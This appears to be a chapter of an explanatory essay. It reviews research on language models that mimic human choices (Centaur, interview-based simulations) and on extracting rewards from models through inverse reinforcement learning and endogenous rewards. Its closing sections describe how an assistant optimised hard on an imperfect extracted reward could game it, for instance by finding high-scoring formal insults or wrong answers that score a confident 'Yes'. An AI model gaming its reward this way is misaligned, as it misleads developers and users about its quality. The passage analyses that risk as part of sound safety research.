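*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes Centaur, a language model that predicts what people do in psychology experiments. The researchers wrote out 160 experiments as text, including about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants. A typical record contains instructions to pick between two slot machines, followed by each choice and the points it earned. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on these records. Only the tokens that stood for human choices counted towards the training error, so this was a very pure form of behavioural cloning. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

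They trained on 90 per cent of the participants and tested on the rest, then moved on to experiments outside the training data. Their measure is the average log loss, where lower is better. The percentages in brackets convert it into the probability that the model typically gave to the choice the person made:

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
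| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| Slot machines with three options | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | – |

The specialised models are formulas that psychologists developed for particular kinds of task. Centaur beat them in all but one of the familiar experiments. The comparison is a little unfair, because psychologists usually fit such formulas to each participant separately, and here the formulas were tested on people they had not been fitted to. Even so, Centaur clearly learned something that carries over to new people and tasks.

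But these tasks cover only a narrow part of life. In many of them, the experimenter tells participants the goal, such as winning as many points as possible, so inferring that they wanted points would reveal only what they were told to do. The records also leave out participants' ages, personalities and circumstances. Centaur's only information about a person is the choices they have already made in the same experiment.

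Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to look for a readable account of how people decide, which is closer to what Ada's sister needs. In one experiment, participants chose between two products that four experts of differing reliability had rated. The researchers gave the records to a second language model, DeepSeek-R1, which generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. They turned this into a formula and looked for choices that Centaur predicted but the formula missed. In every such case, the participant had picked a product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. Replacing the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations improved the formula's score from 181.7 to 71.7 (lower is better), compared with 72.5 for Centaur.

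A mimic can therefore help researchers find out how people decide. The improved formula still doesn't show whether someone is making a mistake when they side with the majority against the best expert.

### Leaving the mimic to choose for itself

Predicting a person's next choice from their real history is easier than behaving like that person from the start. Suppose one slot machine pays out more often for 50 rounds and another for the next 50, and Ada switches machines once, soon after the change. A program that always predicts she will repeat her last choice is wrong only once in the 99 rounds after the first. If it played by itself, it would never switch. Inverse reinforcement learning on this program's behaviour would conclude that Ada prefers a particular machine, when she actually wanted the money.

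*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) tested Centaur for this weakness by feeding its own choices back to it. In a task like the one above, where the chances of winning were 80 and 20 per cent and swapped after 50 rounds, Centaur adjusted only weakly, and in some runs not at all. Llama without the fine-tuning predicted less accurately but switched more convincingly. The study used a simulated learner for comparison rather than people, which limits what the result shows about human behaviour.

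Centaur also differed from people in two further tasks that used human data. People explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, but Centaur did not. It also made far more errors than people in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in its training data and requires the player to notice that a hidden sorting rule has changed.

Binz and colleagues had run similar checks and were satisfied with the results. In the exploration task, Centaur scored 54.1 points on average and people scored 52.8, and Centaur was about as willing as people to try an uncertain option. But the task was designed to measure how behaviour changes with the number of choices left, and these averages can match even if the model's behaviour doesn't change. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) still describes the data that models like Centaur generate as often difficult to distinguish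 from human behaviour, though it also calls for researchers to keep checking simulators against new human data.

Another criticism concerns which parts of its input Centaur uses. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the text it received in the four tasks on which it does best. Centaur still predicted participants better than the specialised models on all four when they removed the instructions and kept the record of play, and when they replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time. When they deleted everything except the choices, it still did better on two of the four.

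Centaur's predictions were best with the original text, so they depend on it to some extent. Liu and Ding suspect that the model relies heavily on statistical cues, such as whether people tend to repeat or alternate their answers. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise suggests that hidden regularities in the dataset may explain part of Centaur's success.

Some of this is what a good predictor should do. The participants never saw the order to answer J, so a program that followed it would have predicted them badly. But the sister needs a mimic that responds to descriptions. When she asks what Ada would do if somebody locked the door, only one sentence distinguishes her question from the ordinary case. A mimic that relies on the pattern of earlier choices may predict what Ada does when the door is open.

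Human limits are also hard to copy. According to Science (2025), critics objected that Centaur could recall too many digits and respond with superhuman speed. Someone who learned about human memory from such a mimic might expect people to remember more than they do, and conclude that Ada forgot her sister's birthday because she didn't care about it. *Position* (2025), which defends simulating people with language models, calls this kind of problem "alienness", meaning that results look accurate but come from mechanisms unlike a person's. Someone who wants only forecasts can ignore alienness until the forecasts start to fail, but it matters sooner to someone who hopes to find Ada's way of planning inside the mimic.

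### Simulating particular people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, built mimics of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions. To simulate a person, the researchers gave a language model the whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, and told it to imitate that person. The people and their simulations then answered the same surveys, played the same economic games and took part in the same experiments. The people repeated all this two weeks later, which showed how consistent they were.

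In the first version of the study, the simulations matched 68.85 per cent of people's answers to 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a widely used American survey. People matched their own earlier answers 81.25 per cent of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the *normalised accuracy* of 0.85 that Park and colleagues report.

The division makes sense because nobody could expect a simulation to predict answers that people themselves change within two weeks. But a score of 0.85 sounds better than it is, because a program can get a high score while knowing little about the individual. A model that knew only people's age, gender, race and politics reached 0.71. A later revision of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, adds an even simpler comparison, in which everyone gets the most common answer to each question:

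| Prediction | Accuracy | Divided by people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Person's own answer two weeks apart | 79.5% | 1 |

The interview simulation therefore covers half the distance between the most common answer and the person's own consistency.

That consistency isn't an upper limit on accuracy either. If Ada's choices vary at random from evening to evening, the chance that two of her evenings match is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A program that always predicts cake is right 80 per cent of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.8/0.68, or 1.18, although it never predicts the fruit. A perfect mimic, which would choose cake at random on 80 per cent of evenings, would score 1.

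Other tests in the revision show more directly that the simulations capture individuals. Park and colleagues compared each one with a generic simulation given no information about the person. Simulations built from demographic facts matched the generic one 75 per cent of the time and the real person only 61 per cent. Those built from both the interview and the person's survey answers matched the generic one 64 per cent of the time and the person 73 per cent. Much of this comes from a small amount of information, since removing 80 per cent of the interview lowered accuracy on the General Social Survey by only 2.3 percentage points.

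The interview directly states the answer to about one survey question in ten, and gives some basis for inferring the answer to about another four. For instance, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. For the remaining half, the model presumably has to rely on what similar people tend to say. This may be why the simulated people's attitudes follow their political ideology more closely than real people's do. Among the real participants, attitudes had an average correlation of 0.26 with political ideology. The average was 0.57 among simulations based on demographic facts, and still 0.38 among simulations given the interviews and surveys. An observer who studied a mimic of Ada would overestimate how well her politics predict her opinions.

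### Choices about money

The surveys mostly record what people say. Park and colleagues' five economic games come closer to testing what people value, because participants had to weigh their own earnings against fairness or another player's gain. In the dictator game, for example, one player decides how to split a sum of money with another.

The interviews didn't help here. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations based on them were off by 0.28 on average, the same as predicting the average choice for everyone. Adding surveys made the error 0.29. Random guessing was off by 0.39, while people's own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. The simulations leaned too far towards whatever would earn the most money, and richer information about the person didn't reduce this. In other research, digital copies of individuals have similarly shown fewer of the usual human biases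 and less variation than the people they represent.

Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves and which values they express, but not how those values affect their behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. A mimic built from an interview with Ada might reproduce her view of herself as a healthy eater but fail to predict that she will eat the cake.

The researchers also fine-tuned a smaller open model on participants' own responses. Fine-tuning lowered the error in the games to 0.24, but it did so by making the model give the same answer for nearly everyone, and the predicted contributions were now too high. Inverse reinforcement learning would probably make the participants seem more generous than they are if run on this model, and more selfish if run on the other kind of mimic.

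The five experiments show a similar problem when circumstances change. In each, researchers gave some participants a different version of a situation and measured how much their responses changed. The simulations ranked the sizes of these effects fairly well, with a correlation of 0.92 for the version that used interviews and surveys. But the effects in that version were typically 4.9 times as large as the real ones. Five experiments are too few to tell how general this is.

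This would be a serious problem for the sister, who compared Ada's behaviour with the door open and locked and found that the warm room came out 0.76 above the cold one. A mimic that got the direction of the lock's effect right but exaggerated its size fivefold would have given her 3.8 instead.

### How a small error in prediction distorts a reward

Accurate forecasts can also hide large errors in rewards. Suppose Ada steps back from an oncoming car 999 times in 1,000, and her mimic predicts 990. If she is Boltzmann-rational with a temperature of 1, her true log-odds give a reward gap of 6.9 in favour of stepping back. The mimic's give 4.6, an error of 2.3, which is larger than her preference for cake over fruit.

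Yet this error adds less than 0.007 to the mimic's average log loss for such choices, about a twentieth of Centaur's improvement over unmodified Llama. Training a model to predict people does little to correct its errors on very rare choices, including choices of the things people try hardest to avoid. A mimic could therefore do very well in every comparison above and still lead to a badly wrong estimate of how much Ada values her life relative to dessert.

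Better mimics would reduce this problem, but prediction scores alone don't show when they are good enough.

### Agreement with people's judgements

Researchers can check an extracted reward against people's judgements of particular answers. If they trained a model on a reward they had chosen, they can also check whether the extraction recovers that reward, a test for which the sister has no equivalent.

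Li and colleagues report that their endogenous reward, which they calculate from a language model's token scores, does better than methods that use a language model as a judge. They say it can also beat reward models trained on expensive human comparisons. If this holds up, developers could avoid paying for those comparisons.

Such results would show that a model's predictions contain a good deal of information about which answers people approve of, but they wouldn't show what the people who wrote the training text want for themselves. A person who marks one explanation of a tax form as clearer than another reveals something about explanations, but almost nothing about how she would trade money against time with her children. Agreement with the majority of judges also doesn't show that the majority is right.

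The reward is probably also fragile when it comes from the probability of the answer itself, because that probability depends on wording. Suppose a mimic answers a question about dessert with "fruit" 30 per cent of the time and recommends cake the other 70 per cent, split equally among four phrasings. "Fruit" has a log-probability of log 0.3, or −1.20, while each cake phrasing has log 0.175, or −1.74. Ranking answers by the endogenous reward puts fruit first, although the mimic recommends cake more than twice as often.

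Length has a similar effect. A 100-token reply in which each token has a probability of 0.8 has a total log-probability of −22.3, while a five-token reply with a probability of 0.5 per token has −3.5. The shorter reply gets the higher reward even though each of its tokens is less probable. Asking the model whether an answer is correct, and scoring the answer by the probability of "Yes", avoids both problems because every candidate's score comes from the same short reply.

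The implicit reward from direct preference optimisation can have a related weakness. It measures how much training raised or lowered the probability of each token in an answer. If developers train an assistant on comparisons in which people prefer "have some fruit" to "have some cake", training raises the probability of "fruit" but may do little for "try an apple", which gives nearly the same advice in different words. The implicit reward would then rank "try an apple" well below "have some fruit", and the developers might not notice, because every example in their training set uses the familiar wording.

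A separately trained reward model usually converts the language model's internal representation of the whole answer into one score instead. If the two pieces of advice have similar representations, they will get similar scores. This should help the reward model score new wordings, although it can still learn to favour the wrong features. The two kinds of reward can therefore agree closely on familiar comparisons but disagree on new ones.

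### Recovering a reward that researchers chose

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, had the advantage of knowing the right answer. They took two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, and used reinforcement learning to make them less toxic. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward. They then tried to recover that reward with a version of the margin method that Abbeel and Ng used for driving:

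1. Collect non-toxic text as examples of good behaviour and toxic text as examples of bad behaviour.
2. Convert each piece of text into the list of numbers by which the original language model represents it.
3. Find weights on those numbers that give the good examples higher scores than the bad ones, with a heavier penalty when a toxic example comes out ahead.

They tested the rewards on 500 sentences, half of them toxic. The smaller model's reward classified 84.15 per cent correctly and the larger model's 88.52 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The paper's abstract gives a lower figure of up to 85 per cent, and its first version reported 80.4 per cent.

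These figures show good agreement with people's labels, but they are weaker evidence that the method recovered the original reward. The extracted rewards classified the sentences slightly better than the classifier used to train the models, whereas a perfect copy of that classifier would have made the same errors and got the same score. The method also relied on examples that the researchers had already divided into toxic and non-toxic. This resembles training a new toxicity classifier, so some of the accuracy may come from that division rather than from what the language models learned in training.

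A simpler experiment in the same paper compares the extracted reward with the true one more directly. The smaller model completed sentences of the form "The person is kind", and the researchers rewarded it for choosing pleasant adjectives. The extracted reward identified 90 per cent of the non-toxic sentences, but its ranking of sentences had a Kendall correlation of only 0.40 with the true ranking. Ignoring ties, this means the two rewards put about 70 per cent of pairs in the same order, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

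The ambiguity from earlier sections also appeared in practice. Joselowitz and colleagues saved the reward after each of 60 rounds of training on the smaller model. Eight of these rewards classified sentences about equally well but scored them differently. Some gave toxic sentences large penalties, while others mainly gave non-toxic sentences large bonuses.

Such differences can matter when an assistant can choose to say nothing, even if both rewards rank a polite reply above a toxic one. The smaller model's reward gave toxic sentences an average score of about +1, and the larger model's gave them about −19. If silence scores 0, an assistant whose only available reply is toxic would send it under the first reward and stay silent under the second.

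Joselowitz and colleagues see the variety as a strength, because it offers several interpretations of what people might prefer and lets a developer choose between them. But these eight rewards came from different moments in one training run, not from eight groups of people with different attitudes to insults. Picking the strictest one may be sensible, but that choice reflects the developer's own judgement about toxicity.

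Reconstructing the models' reward, even perfectly, would be far easier than recovering Ada's values. The researchers knew that the models had a reward, that it concerned toxicity, and that reinforcement learning had pushed the models towards it. An observer of Ada has to establish or assume all of this. The researchers could also generate as much of the models' behaviour as they liked.

### Training a model on an extracted reward

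Joselowitz and colleagues then used the extracted rewards to train new models, and measured how often the models produced toxic text in response to a standard set of prompts:

| Training | Toxic text, 70M model | Toxic text, 410M model |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.38% | 23.65% |
| With the original reward | 6.71% | 22.16% |
| With a good extracted reward | 6.15% | 22.29% |
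| With a poor extracted reward | 16.51% | 23.60% |

For the smaller model, the extracted reward worked about as well as the original, and the slight difference between them is within run-to-run variation. The larger model barely improved with either reward, so it provides little evidence. The last row shows that if extraction fails, the resulting reward can make the smaller model more toxic than it was at the start, as one of these poor rewards did. The poor rewards came from models whose first round of training had gone badly. Joselowitz and colleagues suggest using such failures to detect faults in the original training, which seems a better use for these rewards than guiding a new system.

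These models didn't optimise their rewards very hard. The researchers used a Kullback–Leibler penalty to prevent large changes in behaviour, and they tested the models on the kind of text they had in mind. Good results under these conditions don't show that a model could safely optimise the same reward much harder.

Suppose, for example, that an assistant writes 1,000 possible replies, 100 of which are toxic, and an extracted reward classifies 85 per cent of each kind correctly. If a developer discards every reply that the reward marks as toxic, 765 good replies and 15 toxic ones remain. The toxic share falls from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent, so the reward is an effective filter.

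Now the developer trains the assistant to produce the highest-scoring reply it can find. The average accuracy no longer matters much, because the assistant will concentrate on the few highest-scoring replies. If one of the 15 misclassified replies scores highest, training will push the assistant towards it. The assistant can also write replies that were not among the original 1,000, so training can lead it to much worse errors than the test contained. For example, an insult in unusually formal language might score higher than any polite answer that people write.

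The endogenous reward favours the most likely reply, so an assistant that pursues it tends to give stock answers, and often short ones. Such an assistant is less alarming than one that searches for disguised insults, but it could still be useless, like the teacher in Cohen and colleagues' experiment that learned to say nothing. If the developer uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward instead, the assistant has an incentive to find wrong answers to which the model assigns a high probability of "Yes".

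Developers can limit the damage by stopping early, keeping a penalty for unusual behaviour, and asking people to judge the new replies. People's judgements are the most informative of these because they don't come from the reward under test. They work well for toxicity, since readers usually recognise an insult. They would work less well for an assistant that had spent years arranging Ada's life around a reward inferred from her mimic. Ada could say whether she was content, but her tastes might have adapted to what the assistant gave her.
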